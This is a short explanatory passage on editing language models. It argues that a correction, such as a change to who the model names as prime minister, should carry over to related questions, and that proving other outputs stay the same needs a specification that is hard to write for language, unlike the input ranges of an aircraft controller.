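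A guarantee that nothing else changes would also be the wrong goal for most corrections. An edit that changes who the model names as prime minister should also change its answers to paraphrases and to questions about who lives at 10 Downing Street. The developer therefore has to specify the inputs for which the output may change before anyone can prove that the other outputs stay the same. For an aircraft controller, these inputs can be a range of positions and angles, but it is much harder to write a set of inequalities that covers every question whose answer depends on who is prime minister. Where concepts overlap inside the model, some damage to neighboring concepts may be unavoidable.
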